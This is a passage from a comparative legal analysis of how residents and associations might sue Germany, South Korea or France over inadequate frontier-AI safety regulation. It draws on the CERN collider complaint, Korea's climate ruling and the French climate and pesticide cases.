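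The KI-MIG covers the competent authorities, support for innovation and fines (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt 2026, section 1), but it sets no standard for how safe an AI model must be. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates energy and telephone networks, the main supervisor. Anyone can complain to the agency that a company is breaking the EU rules. This procedure doesn't help people who object that the rules themselves are too weak, so the Court could hardly require the residents to try it first.

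The residents could attack the KI-MIG as an inadequate statute. They would have to argue that it falls significantly short of the protection that Article 2(2) requires because it contains no controls on frontier AI. The government could reply that the statute was never meant to contain such controls, since the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models and EU harmonisation limits what Germany may add. In Neubauer, the Court could apply the Basic Law because EU law did not fully determine the German climate targets. The government would say that EU law does fully determine the rules for frontier models on the European market.

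A complaint about an omission fits the facts better. If the KI-MIG only assigns tasks to authorities, catastrophic risk is outside its intended scope, and the statute should not block the complaint. The residents would argue that the Bundestag has never legislated on this danger, as it had never legislated on triage. The order of January 2022 counts against them, and so does the fact that people in Germany have some protection, even if it comes from the EU. A chamber would quite likely refuse the complaint on this ground, and might not give reasons.

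The claimants could improve their chances by suing over a gap that the EU has left to its member states. The AI Act exempts military AI, and also models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. If Germany had no binding safeguards against a catastrophic accident in one of these areas, the claim of complete inaction would be more credible and the objection from EU law much weaker. This suit would be narrower than the test claim.

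Several residents of different ages should sign the complaint, each explaining how the danger threatens their own life. A challenge to the KI-MIG must reach the Court by the end of 28 July 2027, one year after the act took effect. A complaint about the state's failure to act has no fixed deadline, but the Court may decide that the KI-MIG covers the subject and that the residents should have challenged the act instead. If they file only the complaint about the failure to act and the Court decides this in 2028, it will be too late to challenge the act. It is safer to file both before the July deadline, with the challenge to the KI-MIG as the alternative.

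## Germany: the complaint against the CERN particle collider

In 2008, a German woman living in Zurich asked the German courts to make the government act against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then about to start up near Geneva. She feared that it would create tiny black holes that would grow until they swallowed the Earth. The government believed this danger did not exist, whereas nobody in the later Neubauer case disputed that climate change was dangerous. She lost in every court, and the judges' reasons show what a complainant must establish before a court will consider a technological catastrophe that has never happened.

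### The route through Cologne and Münster

The collider belongs to CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research, which Germany and 19 other states supported at the time. It collides two beams of protons that travel in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel. CERN has immunity in the courts of its member states, so a suit against the collider in Switzerland failed, according to Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*.

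The complainant sued Germany, which has a vote on CERN's governing council. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), she wanted the government to use its powers under international law to have CERN limit the collider to energies that older accelerators had already reached. She argued that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left.

Because the complainant was asking ministers to act, she had to begin in the administrative courts. She asked the Cologne administrative court for an interim order, which a court can grant quickly while the full case is pending. The court refused on 8 September 2008, two days before the planned start-up, and the Higher Administrative Court in Münster ruled against her in November and again in December. The courts found the danger too unlikely, held that the government had investigated and assessed the risk, and saw no sign that it had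 ignored a relevant scenario.

She then filed a constitutional complaint about the refusal of interim relief. The Federal Constitutional Court did not require her to finish the full case first, because a final judgment would probably come only after the collider had reached the energy she feared. If she was right, she would by then have lost her rights for good. AI claimants could use the same exception to try to stop something with a set date, such as a planned release, but the test claim has no comparable deadline.

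### CERN's safety reports

CERN had commissioned two safety reviews, published in 2003 and 2008. In the second, Ellis, Giudice and three other physicists considered black holes and several other hypothetical objects and found no risk from any of them. A committee of outside scientists endorsed their report, according to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*.

The physicists argued that the collider might produce no black holes at all. If it did, they should evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a predicted but unobserved process in which black holes lose mass. Even if that theory was wrong, cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and the Earth has survived them. KIT, a technical university in Karlsruhe, calculated that matching the number of natural collisions on Earth over several billion years would take about a million such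 colliders.

Critics of the cosmic-ray argument objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams meeting head on might stay. According to Cartlidge, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection in 2008. Some white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, would stop even the fast black holes, and astronomers can see that these stars still exist.

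German institutions also addressed the black-hole warning themselves. The country's particle physicists rejected it in August 2008 in KET's statement *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008). Parliament's research service examined it in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), which was revised three days before the Cologne ruling.

### What the complainant had to substantiate

On 18 February 2010, a chamber of three justices refused the complaint as inadmissible. They held that the right to life in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law does not entitle anyone to protection from every imaginable risk or oblige the state to disprove every warning by experiment.

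The justices nevertheless set demanding standards for the state. The greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause apocalyptic harm, that outcome must be "practically excluded" according to current science and technology. Where experts discuss a comprehensible way in which a catastrophe could happen, or at least cannot completely rule it out, public authorities must take suitable precautions. If the authorities are themselves taking part in the risky activity, they must stop. But the justices classed merely hypothetical chains of events as residual risks, which everyone in a technological society has to bear.

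The complainant did not benefit from these standards because she had not shown that a danger existed. To do so, the justices said, a complainant must do more than point to isolated warnings or express distrust of physics. The warning must

- deal with the attempts that others have made to refute it,
- meet the technical level of the field and not depend on ideas that contradict its accepted knowledge, and
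- describe a causal path that other people can test independently.

The complainant must also show that the state has taken no precautions, or obviously unsuitable ones.

Her complaint failed on each point about the warning. She attacked a theorem on which the collider's safety did not depend. She also relied on ideas she called "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account no scientist had published or even outlined. The second seems to come from Otto Rössler, a German biochemist and the best-known critic of the collider. According to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, he argued that black holes pass through neutron stars without friction because the stars are superfluid, so the stars' survival does not show that the collider is safe. Her reasoning was also circular, since her evidence that the experiments were dangerous was the disaster she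 expected them to cause. The justices feared that accepting such arguments would let opponents stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

She could not make up for this by pointing to the size of the harm. Even when a warning concerns the destruction of the Earth, the state has to step in only if the warning is substantiated. The justices contrasted her case with two rulings on nuclear power from the 1970s, including Kalkar. In those cases, everybody agreed that radioactivity could kill, and the dispute was over whether engineers could control it, whereas the government denied that the CERN collider posed any danger.

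Under this approach, the newer a technology is, the harder it is to substantiate a warning about it, because less has been published about how it might fail. The justices partly addressed this problem by giving the state a heightened responsibility when it enters unknown territory. The state must gather as much information as possible and analyse the risk with expert help. A complainant who cannot prove the danger might therefore still be able to challenge a government that never investigated it.

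### A minority view and judges without physics

In the justices' view, the executive has to weigh competing scientific opinions, and judges only check how it did so. They therefore did not decide whether a small black hole could destroy the Earth. The executive must consider every tenable scientific view but need not follow each one, and it may rely on knowledge that has stood up to testing.

The justices did examine each side's claims. Even the scientists who thought a disaster possible argued only that nobody had disproved their theoretical models, which rested on many uncertain assumptions. Most of the physicists who had studied the question rejected those assumptions outright. The justices held that an idea does not create reasonable doubt just because the majority cannot refute it by experiment, because otherwise the constant disagreements in nuclear physics would make experiments impossible.

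The American lawyer Johnson (2009) thought courts could examine such disputes more closely without mastering the physics. According to Cartlidge, Johnson proposed that judges ask whether the underlying theory is settled, whether the experts might have made a mistake and whether they have a stake in the answer. Physicists at Los Alamos made such a mistake in 1954, when they underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb by a factor of three because they had overlooked the effects of one form of lithium. Johnson also objected that only one member of the 2008 safety panel came from outside CERN, whereas all but one member of the 2003 panel did. CERN replied that outside scientists had reviewed the panel's work.

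John Ellis, a member of the panel, answered that a court must ask whether the science is right. Ellis had the better argument about the collider, because the existence of white dwarfs doesn't depend on who employs the physicist citing them. Johnson's questions are more useful where no such observation is available, and Johnson suggested artificial intelligence as one field where judges could ask them.

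### The later rulings in Münster and Strasbourg

The complainant continued her full case in the administrative courts. In October 2012 the court in Münster rejected it on appeal, finding no objective reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). By then the collider had been running for years, and its physicists had announced a new particle that July.

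On 26 August 2008, another group of critics filed a complaint with the Strasbourg Court against CERN and its 20 member states. The three main signatories came from Switzerland, Germany and Austria. They requested interim measures, which the Court can use to prevent irreparable harm while it considers a case. The Court refused three days later without giving reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* noted that the complaint about the right to life was still undecided. The refusal therefore reveals little about how the Court would treat the evidence in an AI case, but it shows that judges can decide an urgent request within days.

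The Court has since become more explicit about what applicants must show. According to Climate Case Chart, it stated in *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* in December 2025 that Article 2 ECHR requires a serious, real and sufficiently identifiable threat to an individual's life. It added that the individual applicants had given no concrete information about how climate change affected them. If the Court applied that test to AI, residents who described only a danger to humanity would probably fail. Keller and Ganesan, in *The Use of Scientific Experts in Environmental Cases*, criticise how the Court evaluates scientific evidence, including proof of causation.

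### Why the order might block an AI complaint

A government facing the test claim in Germany would cite the CERN order first, because many warnings about AI rest on the kind of argument the justices rejected. People who say that nobody has proved frontier AI safe are asking the state to refute a warning. If they say instead that even a one per cent chance of extinction justifies controls, they are relying on the size of the harm and still have to explain how they arrived at that figure.

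The causal path is an even bigger problem. Researchers can measure how emissions lead to warming, but the path from an AI model to a disaster has several steps, and experts disagree about most of them. Some people fear a system so much cleverer than its designers that it defeats every safeguard in ways no one can foresee. They may be right, but a court would struggle to find anything in that account that others could test.

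The government could also say that it had consulted experts, considered the pessimists' warnings and made its own assessment. Judges would then have little room to disagree, because experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely and the Constitutional Court in 2010 left this kind of disagreement to the executive.

### Why it might not

The claimants would answer that the collider case depended on a scientific consensus that does not exist for AI. Most of the relevant physicists ruled out a disaster and had observations to support them. No settled theory rules out loss of control of AI or mass deaths from it, and frontier models have no natural equivalent whose long record could show that they are safe. Many AI researchers consider a catastrophe possible. Germany signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it would struggle to argue in court that the danger is imaginary.

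On these facts, the passages on reasonable doubt would favour the claimants. They would have to prove only a comprehensible possibility that experts discuss or cannot completely exclude, not any particular probability. Disagreement about the numbers would help them a little, since both sides in a serious dispute over whether the chance is one per cent or twenty accept that the danger exists.

Plaintiffs could also compare AI with nuclear power. If the government and the developers accept that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the argument is about whether safeguards can contain a known hazard, as it was in the Kalkar case. The comparison is imperfect because physicists understood radioactivity far better than anyone understands what the next AI model will be able to do.

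The justices in the CERN case also considered freedom of research, and accepted some residual risk because large experiments in basic science would otherwise be impossible. A company selling an AI service could invoke its freedom to do business, but would find it harder to present its product as basic research. The government might reply that the "practically excluded" standard was also written for scientific projects.

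The claimants have the better argument on whether a danger exists if they choose their scenario carefully. A complaint about AI-assisted biological weapons could explain what a model contributes, what an attacker would still have to do and where present safeguards fail, citing published evidence for each point. It should also answer the best sceptical research. A complaint about superintelligence in general would be much easier to reject on the court's 2010 reasoning, even if superintelligence is the greater danger.

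Even if the claimants succeeded on this point, they would still have to show that the state's precautions are absent or obviously unsuitable, which the EU's AI Act makes difficult. They would have a stronger case if Germany itself were developing or operating a dangerous system, for example for military use, because the justices held that a state must stop taking part in a catastrophic risk.

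## South Korea: a constitutional complaint where an AI statute exists

Unlike Germany, South Korea has its own general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets safety requirements for the most powerful models. People who think the act is too weak could challenge it in the country's Constitutional Court. In August 2024, that court found a climate statute unconstitutional because it set no emission targets for 2031 to 2049. The court gave parliament 18 months to amend the statute, the same period the test claim asks for.

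### The complaint under Article 68(1)

Article 68(1) of the Constitutional Court Act lets anyone file a complaint if the "exercise or non-exercise" of public authority infringes their constitutional rights, so it expressly covers failures to act. As in Germany, complainants must first exhaust other remedies. According to Verfassungsblog's *Bringing the Courts to the Constitution* (2026), they must file within 90 days of learning of the violation and within one year of its occurrence. These limits are tighter than in Germany, where complainants have a full year to challenge a statute even if they knew about it from the start.

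Until 2026, the article excluded court judgments from constitutional complaints. People with a grievance against a ministry had to sue in the ordinary courts first and could not then challenge the judgment in the Constitutional Court. A reform in force since 12 March 2026 lets them challenge it within 30 days of the final judgment. German law has long allowed such challenges. The reform could also work against claimants in AI cases, because the government can now argue that they can start in an administrative court and still reach the Constitutional Court.

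Korean law treats legislative omissions much as German law does. People who think a statute is incomplete must challenge the statute itself within the time limits. If parliament has passed no law at all, they must show that the constitution requires one.

The association in the test claim would probably have to support the complaint without being a complainant itself. In 2008, a political party joined people who feared mad cow disease in challenging relaxed import rules for American beef. The Constitutional Court turned the party away because only human beings have a right to life and physical safety.

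### The climate complaints

The Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) decided four climate complaints together. According to the campaign group Solutions for Our Climate (2024), 19 young people aged 13 to 19 filed the first in March 2020. A second followed in October 2021. The third, filed in June 2022, came from a group of children aged ten or younger, one of whom had not yet been born. *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea*, a memo by Plan 1.5, reports that 51 activists and citizens filed the last complaint in July 2023, that the National Human Rights Commission supported the complainants, and that the Court held two public hearings.

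The justices did not ask whether climate change threatened these complainants more than other Koreans. The residents in the test claim could likewise expect not to be asked whether AI threatens them more than others. The justices also did not send the complainants to the administrative courts, where citizens have almost no way to challenge a target for being too low.

#### The duty to protect

Article 10 of the South Korean constitution obliges the state to guarantee fundamental rights, and Article 35 gives citizens a right to a healthy and pleasant environment. The Court held that these articles require the state to protect people even when private individuals cause the harm. It based its ruling on the right to a healthy environment and did not examine the right to life separately. It also cited Article 34(6), which requires the state to try to prevent disasters. AI claimants would do better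 to rely on the right to life together with Articles 10 and 34(6), because the Court said the duty to protect applies at least where life and physical safety are at stake.

The Constitutional Court leaves the choice of means to parliament and the government. It asks only whether the state has taken minimum measures that are appropriate and effective, a test it calls the prohibition of insufficient protection. The justices use scientific facts and international standards to establish what kind of danger the state faces, then ask what features protection against it must have. Because greenhouse gases accumulate and their effects are irreversible, the Court's climate ruling required targets that matched Korea's share of the global effort, did not shift excessive burdens to the future and could bring emissions down.

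#### Nineteen years without a number

Article 8(1) of the climate statute required the government to cut emissions by at least 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, and a government decree raised this to 40 per cent. The statute's next fixed target was carbon neutrality by 2050. In between, the government had to review its targets every five years and make each one stricter than the last, but nothing determined how much stricter.

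All nine justices found this insufficient. They reasoned that a government that sets each target according to conditions at the time will be tempted to spare industry now and leave the harder cuts for later. Businesses also need to know the targets long in advance to invest in cleaner equipment.

The justices found that Article 8(1) also breached statutory reservation, under which parliament itself must decide matters essential to fundamental rights. They held that parliament should have put at least rough figures in the statute. The Court thought it should review this kind of legislation more strictly because legislators who face regular elections may neglect long-term problems, and the people who will suffer most cannot yet vote. It quoted a 12-year-old complainant who had told the hearing that the lawsuit was the only thing she could do.

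#### What the complainants lost

The complainants also challenged the 2030 target. They calculated that if countries divided the world's remaining emissions under a 1.5°C warming limit by population, Korea would use up its share by about 2025. The justices replied that every method of dividing those emissions was open to dispute, and left the target to parliament and the government.

The complainants also objected that the statute did not require the state to make up later for missed emissions cuts. The Court considered the existing safeguards adequate until 2030, since the government checks progress every year and an emissions trading scheme covers 73.5 per cent of national emissions. It refused to examine the government's climate investment plan, because a budget plan binds only state bodies.

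The closest vote was on how the government had calculated its 40 per cent cut. It had compared total emissions in 2018 with net emissions in 2030, after subtracting what forests and other measures would remove. Using net emissions for both years would have given a cut of only 36.4 per cent. Five justices held that this method violated the constitution and four disagreed. A constitutional complaint needs six votes to succeed, so the complainants lost despite having a majority.

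### The missed deadline

The Court declared Article 8(1) incompatible with the constitution but kept it in force and gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to amend it. Annulling the article would also have removed the 2030 target, and the justices noted that this would defeat the purpose of their ruling even if parliament missed the deadline. Annulment is therefore a poor threat when claimants argue that a law protects people too little. If the Court struck down the safety duties in the AI Basic Act, the claimants would be worse off.

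The National Assembly missed the deadline. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* attributes the delay partly to political instability and elections. In June, the climate minister said that the parties and ministries had failed to agree (김, 2026, *김성환 기후장관 “탄소중립법 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야*). The Assembly passed an amendment on 26 August 2026, two years after the ruling. It sets emissions cuts of 53 to 61 per cent by 2035, 69 to 80 per cent by 2040 and 84 to 90 per cent by 2045.

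Critics think that the amendment repeats the old fault. According to *탄소감축 경로 법에 명시됐지만… 부담은 미래세대에* (2026), an article in the news magazine 한겨레21, emissions trading and other important rules follow the lower figures, which spread the cuts evenly up to 2050. In a consultation organised by parliament, 77.9 per cent of the citizens' panel had preferred faster cuts at the start. The Court had required figures but left parliament to choose them. AI claimants who win a similar ruling would probably get a similar compromise.

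### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act covers generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields and "high-performance" AI. Only the last category matters for the test claim. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), it covers systems trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The companies responsible may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on what they have done. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* places these duties in Article 32.

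The Korean parliament has legislated on frontier AI safety, and a government defending the test claim would start with that fact. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the legal safety duties as a world first. Their claim is doubtful, because the EU's AI Act already imposed duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

Enforcement is light for now. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year for fines in its release on the draft decree, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The US International Trade Administration says the ministry is also generally postponing investigations, except where there is serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Fines can reach 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars, according to Park (2026). An IAPP opinion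 piece, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

### Is a missing safeguard like a missing target?

A complaint that parliament has done nothing about frontier AI would probably fail because Article 32 exists. The residents would have to challenge the act for what it leaves out, as the climate complainants did.

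The computing threshold is the most promising target. Parliament left the number to a government decree, so ministers could raise it tenfold without a parliamentary vote and free many developers from their duties. In the climate statute, parliament set a minimum emissions cut of 35 per cent for 2030 and let ministers decide only how far to exceed it. The Court accepted that arrangement but rejected the one for later years because the statute set no figure for them. AI claimants could argue that parliament must similarly limit how high the threshold may go.

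The government would reply that cutting emissions restricts almost everyone's freedom and therefore needs broad agreement in parliament, whereas a computing threshold is a technical matter that affects a few companies. It could add that training methods change too quickly for parliament to keep up. This is a serious argument, but a statute could set an upper limit and let ministers adjust the threshold below it. Winning might also achieve little, because parliament could copy the current threshold into the act.

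A more important omission is that the act requires developers to manage risk without defining how much risk is too much. The climate ruling offers the claimants some support, because the justices wrote that nobody can measure the state's progress without numerical targets, and the same is true of a duty to manage risk that has no stated limit. But parliament had already set the goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, and the Court found only that the statute had no reliable way of reaching it. Parliament has set no comparable goal for AI safety, so the claimants would be asking the justices to set one, which they avoided doing for emissions.

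Arguments that the threshold is too high or the fines too low would resemble the failed challenge to the 40 per cent target. The claimants would need a figure that is hard to dispute. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which South Korea co-hosted, governments agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The agreement shows that they thought such thresholds necessary, but it did not set any.

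The beef case may be a closer precedent than the climate case. The government had taken some precautions against mad cow disease, and people disagreed about how dangerous the beef was. The Court rejected the complaint because the import rules were not plainly inadequate in light of the science and international standards. AI claimants would face the same reasoning if the justices saw frontier AI as a disputed risk that the state had already begun to regulate.

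The grace period raises a different problem because the ministry is holding back duties that parliament imposed. The five justices who objected to the emissions arithmetic wrote that the executive may not lower a level of protection set by parliament. Claimants could cite that opinion, although it did not become the ruling. The ministry would point to its exception for loss of life, but in a catastrophe, an investigation that starts after people have died cannot prevent their deaths.

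#### A new starting date

The time limits could end the case before the court considers its merits. Residents who knew about the AI Basic Act when it took effect in January 2026 probably had only until April to challenge it. The one-year limit expires in January 2027, even for people who had not heard of the act.

The climate complainants avoided this difficulty by filing each of their four complaints less than 90 days after a new decree, statute or plan. AI claimants could likewise prepare a complaint in advance and file it soon after parliament amends Article 32 or ministers change the threshold. If the ministry extends the grace period in 2027, they could try to challenge that decision, though the government would argue that a suit against a ministry must go to the administrative courts first.

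### Developers at home

South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The government's plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists securing AI models among its twelve strategic areas. Plaintiffs can show causation more easily than in the Netherlands, because South Korea has domestic AI developers and its rules directly govern what companies in the country build.

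The advantage depends on what those companies are building. If their models stay below 10²⁶ operations, Article 32 does not apply to them, and the government can argue that the models are too weak to cause mass deaths. The residents would then need evidence that smaller models can be just as dangerous, for example because a developer has found a way to get more ability from less computing. That evidence would also help show that a threshold based on computing alone is unsuitable, which is a better argument than arguing for a lower number.

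The government could defend light AI rules by pointing to the industry it hopes to create. In the climate case, the Court accepted that an economy built on manufacturing could justify slower emissions cuts before 2030. But the justices also treated the wish to protect industry as a reason not to let the government alone set later targets. Claimants in an AI case could use that reasoning against the science ministry, which both promotes Korean AI and enforces the act.

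If six justices agreed with the residents, the Court could grant nearly everything in the test claim. It could find that the act violates the constitution and set a date by which parliament must amend it, leaving the content to parliament. The young people who filed the first climate complaint waited four years and five months for their ruling and another two years for the amendment. On the same timetable, an AI complaint would not produce new rules until the 2030s.

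## France: challenging a refusal to act and suing for administrative fault

Claimants who object to French inaction on AI would have to go to the administrative courts, where they could challenge a refusal to act or sue for administrative fault. The Constitutional Council reviews a new law if politicians refer it, or an older one if a party to a lawsuit objects to it, but nobody can ask it to rule that parliament should have legislated. South Koreans, by contrast, can ask their Constitutional Court to examine a gap in a statute.

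To challenge a refusal to act, claimants first ask the government to take measures. If ministers do not reply within two months, the law treats their silence as a refusal, and the claimants can ask a court to annul it and order the government to act. In a suit for administrative fault, claimants demand compensation or repair for harm they blame on a culpable failure to act. Climate campaigners have won both kinds of case, the first in Grande-Synthe and the second in the Affaire du siècle ("case of the century").

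### Grande-Synthe: silence as a refusal

Grande-Synthe is a low-lying coastal town near Dunkirk. In November 2018 its mayor, Damien Carême, wrote to the president, the prime minister and the environment minister, for the town and in his own name. He asked for measures to cut France's emissions, for immediate adaptation to climate change, and for laws and regulations to make the climate a mandatory priority. None of them answered, and in January 2019 the town and the mayor sued in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

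In *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (2020), the Conseil d'État ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the refusal to propose legislation, because submitting a bill to parliament concerns the relationship between the constitutional powers, which administrative judges do not review. The request for a climate priority in regulations failed because the town had not argued it precisely enough. The adaptation request failed because the town relied only on an article of the Paris Agreement that has no direct effect. Chabason (2020), in *La décision « Commune de Grande-Synthe »*, still considered the interim decision largely favourable to the claimants, because the request for measures to cut emissions survived.

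The government argued that Grande-Synthe had no standing because climate change threatens many towns. The judges answered that the town was highly exposed to flooding and drought, and that other towns' exposure did not weaken its interest. They reasoned that the worst effects might not come until 2030 or 2040, but only early action could prevent them. They rejected the mayor's own claim to standing, which he based on his being a citizen and on the risk that his home might flood by 2040.

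#### The targets

The judges measured the refusal against two targets for 2030. A French statute set a target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels, and an EU regulation required France to cut certain emissions by 37 per cent from 2005 levels. To meet these targets, government decrees set "carbon budgets", ceilings on emissions over periods of several years. France had exceeded the first ceiling, for 2015 to 2018, and in 2020 the government raised the second, which postponed most of the cuts. The Conseil d'État gave the government three months to show that its refusal to do more was compatible with the targets.

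The government replied that a climate bill then before parliament would, with existing measures, bring the cut to about 38 per cent. The judges took this as an admission that existing measures were not enough. In *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (2021), they annulled the refusal and ordered the prime minister to take "all useful measures" within nine months. They did not examine the town's other arguments because it had won on the targets, so the decision does not establish what the right to life requires of the French state.

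AI claimants could use the case's procedural rule that judges assess a refusal to act by the law and facts on the day they decide. This is because annulling a refusal is useful only if the government must then act. An association could therefore add evidence about new AI models while its case was pending. This would ease the problem of outdated evidence, which Dutch claimants face on appeal.

#### Compliance by the standards of 2021

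In May 2023, the Conseil d'État found that despite the government's further measures, it was still not credible enough that greenhouse gas emissions would stay on course, according to its press release *Emissions de gaz à effet de serre*. The court set a new deadline of 30 June 2024 and required progress reports, but imposed no penalty.

In *Municipality of Grande-Synthe and others* (2025), the Conseil d'État declared both orders fully carried out. Emissions had stayed below the adjusted ceiling every year since 2019, and an official projection based on measures adopted by the end of 2023 showed a 39.5 per cent cut by 2030. The judges expected later measures to increase that cut and considered the targets "reasonably attainable". They refused the associations' request for a penalty of €75 million for every six months of delay.

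The EU had meanwhile raised France's target from 37 to 47.5 per cent. The judges did not consider the new target because it came after the 2021 decision, so enforcing it requires a new suit. Notre Affaire à Tous (2025), one of the associations involved, has since challenged ministers' silent refusals in November 2024 to set a path for gross and net emissions. An order about AI would probably go out of date much sooner. If judges ordered the state in 2028 to meet that year's safety standards, the government could show in 2031 that it had met them, even if the models had changed completely.

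The Conseil d'État sometimes makes the state pay for delay. In 2017 it annulled the government's refusal to draw up adequate air-quality plans, and in April 2025 it was still settling the penalty payments (Conseil d'État, 2025).

### The Affaire du siècle: repairing excess emissions

Oxfam France, Notre Affaire à Tous, Greenpeace France and the Fondation pour la Nature et l'Homme sued the state in the Paris administrative court in March 2019. More than two million people had signed their petition, but the signatures did not affect their standing to sue.

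The four associations did not have to show harm to particular people because they relied on ecological damage, a category parliament added to the Civil Code in 2016. It covers significant damage to ecosystems or to the collective benefits people draw from the environment. The parties that may sue under Article 1248 include associations that have existed for at least five years and whose purpose is to protect the environment.

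On 3 February 2021, the court held the state at fault for exceeding its first carbon budget and responsible for the part of the damage that the excess had caused. France had also missed targets for renewable energy and energy efficiency, but the judges did not think these failures had contributed directly enough to the damage. They awarded each association one euro for the harm to the interests it defends.

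The same court ordered repair on 14 October 2021. France had emitted about 62 million tonnes too much, but a sharp fall in emissions in 2020 offset some 47 million tonnes. The state had to make up the remaining 15 million by the end of 2022. Three months earlier, in Grande-Synthe, the Conseil d'État had refused to treat the same fall as proof of progress, because the pandemic had caused it and emissions might rebound. The courts treated the fall differently because a judge who orders repair measures the damage that remains and counts every avoided tonne, whatever the reason, whereas the Conseil d'État was assessing whether France was on course for its 2030 target.

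In December 2023, the Paris court rejected the associations' request for a penalty of €1.1 billion. It found that the state had compensated for the excess emissions, though a few months late. The associations attributed much of the fall in emissions to the energy crisis and a mild winter.

### Justice pour le vivant: how the state assesses pesticides

The pesticide case Justice pour le vivant ("justice for the living") is a closer parallel to an AI case, because the claimants objected to how the state assesses the risks of a technology. To sell a pesticide in France, a company needs authorisation from ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and occupational health safety. Five associations argued that the agency's methods were out of date and that the state had broken its promises to reduce pesticide use.

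In June 2023 the Paris administrative court ordered the government to bring pesticide use back in line with its Ecophyto reduction plan. The court also found the assessment procedure deficient but refused to order its reform, according to a fact sheet by Notre Affaire à Tous (2025).

On 3 September 2025, the Cour administrative d'appel de Paris (2025) reversed the result on both points. The state had missed its targets of cutting pesticide use by 25 per cent by 2020 and 50 per cent by 2025, but the court found no fault because the targets were in action plans that parliament had not meant to be binding. A 2009 statute that aimed to halve pesticide use within ten years did not help the associations either, because it only set general objectives.

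This suggests that plaintiffs may not find a measurable standard for AI in a government strategy. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Grande-Synthe, where the statutory climate target was also worded as an objective of national policy. The difference may be that an EU regulation also bound France to a specific figure and that decrees had turned the climate objective into emissions ceilings for each period.

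The associations could not argue that French rules on assessing pesticides were too weak, because EU law fully harmonises those rules and France may not add to them. But they could show that ANSES applied them badly. EU law requires assessors to use the most reliable data and the latest research, while ANSES relied heavily on European guidance documents that were often old. For risks to bees, it considered a 2013 document better than the officially adopted 2002 one, but only recommended that companies use the newer one. Its own scientific council had advised it to look beyond the guidance. The judges concluded that ANSES was not applying the EU regulation properly in line with the precautionary principle, particularly for species that pesticides are not meant to kill.

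The state also argued that pollution and the decline of wildlife have many causes. According to the campaign group PAN Europe (2025), the judges held the state liable because the poor assessments had made the damage worse, even though they were not the only cause. A text published by the Sénat says the judges ordered the state to assess risks using the latest science and, where necessary, to re-examine products already on the market. PAN Europe adds that the state had six months to set a timetable for this review.

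As in Urgenda, the state largely did not dispute the danger. The agriculture ministry did not contest that pesticides had contaminated soil and water, or that biodiversity had declined.

### The rulings of October 2023 on public policy

On 11 October 2023, the Conseil d'État explained in two cases about the police what judges may do when the state fails to ensure respect for the law. They may order measures to end a breach, but they may not set public policy themselves or order the authorities to set it.

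Before ordering the state to act, the judges look for a clear breach of a legal rule, considering how serious or frequent the failures are. They then ask whether some administrative measure would directly and certainly help prevent further breaches. Finally, they decide whether the state is legally bound to do more, given what it has already done, the difficulty of the task and the resources it has or ought to have. If the state must do more, the judges normally let it choose the measures. They can order a particular measure only if the state cannot comply with the law without it.

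In *Ligue des droits de l'homme et autre* (2023), two human rights groups complained that police officers often failed to visibly wear the identification numbers that regulations required. The groups supplied photographs, videos and witness statements, which the interior minister could not refute. The judges gave him 12 months to enforce the rule and make the numbers, then less than eight millimetres high, easier to read.

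In *Amnesty International France et autres* (2023), several organisations brought a group action over identity checks that target people because of their perceived origin. The judges accepted that these checks were not just isolated incidents and clearly breached the ban on discrimination, but they rejected the claim. The organisations wanted France to change the law on identity checks, create an independent authority, sign a further protocol to the ECHR and redefine relations between the police and the public. Some of these measures required legislation or concerned foreign relations, and the judges thought the demands as a whole amounted to a new policy.

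The second ruling is troubling because the court ordered nothing for the victims of a proven breach, not even changes to training or discipline, which ministers control. It also shows how much depends on what claimants request. On the same day, the same judges granted a request for larger numbers on uniforms and rejected one for a different kind of policing.

### The test claim as a challenge to a refusal

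The residents in the test claim should stay out of this action because their position resembles the mayor's. The association has better prospects. In the police identification case, the Conseil d'État judged each claimant's standing by what it asked for. It heard the two human rights groups but turned away unions of magistrates and lawyers because the identification numbers did not affect their members' working conditions or rights. The association's articles should therefore cover the danger it sues over, as in the Netherlands.

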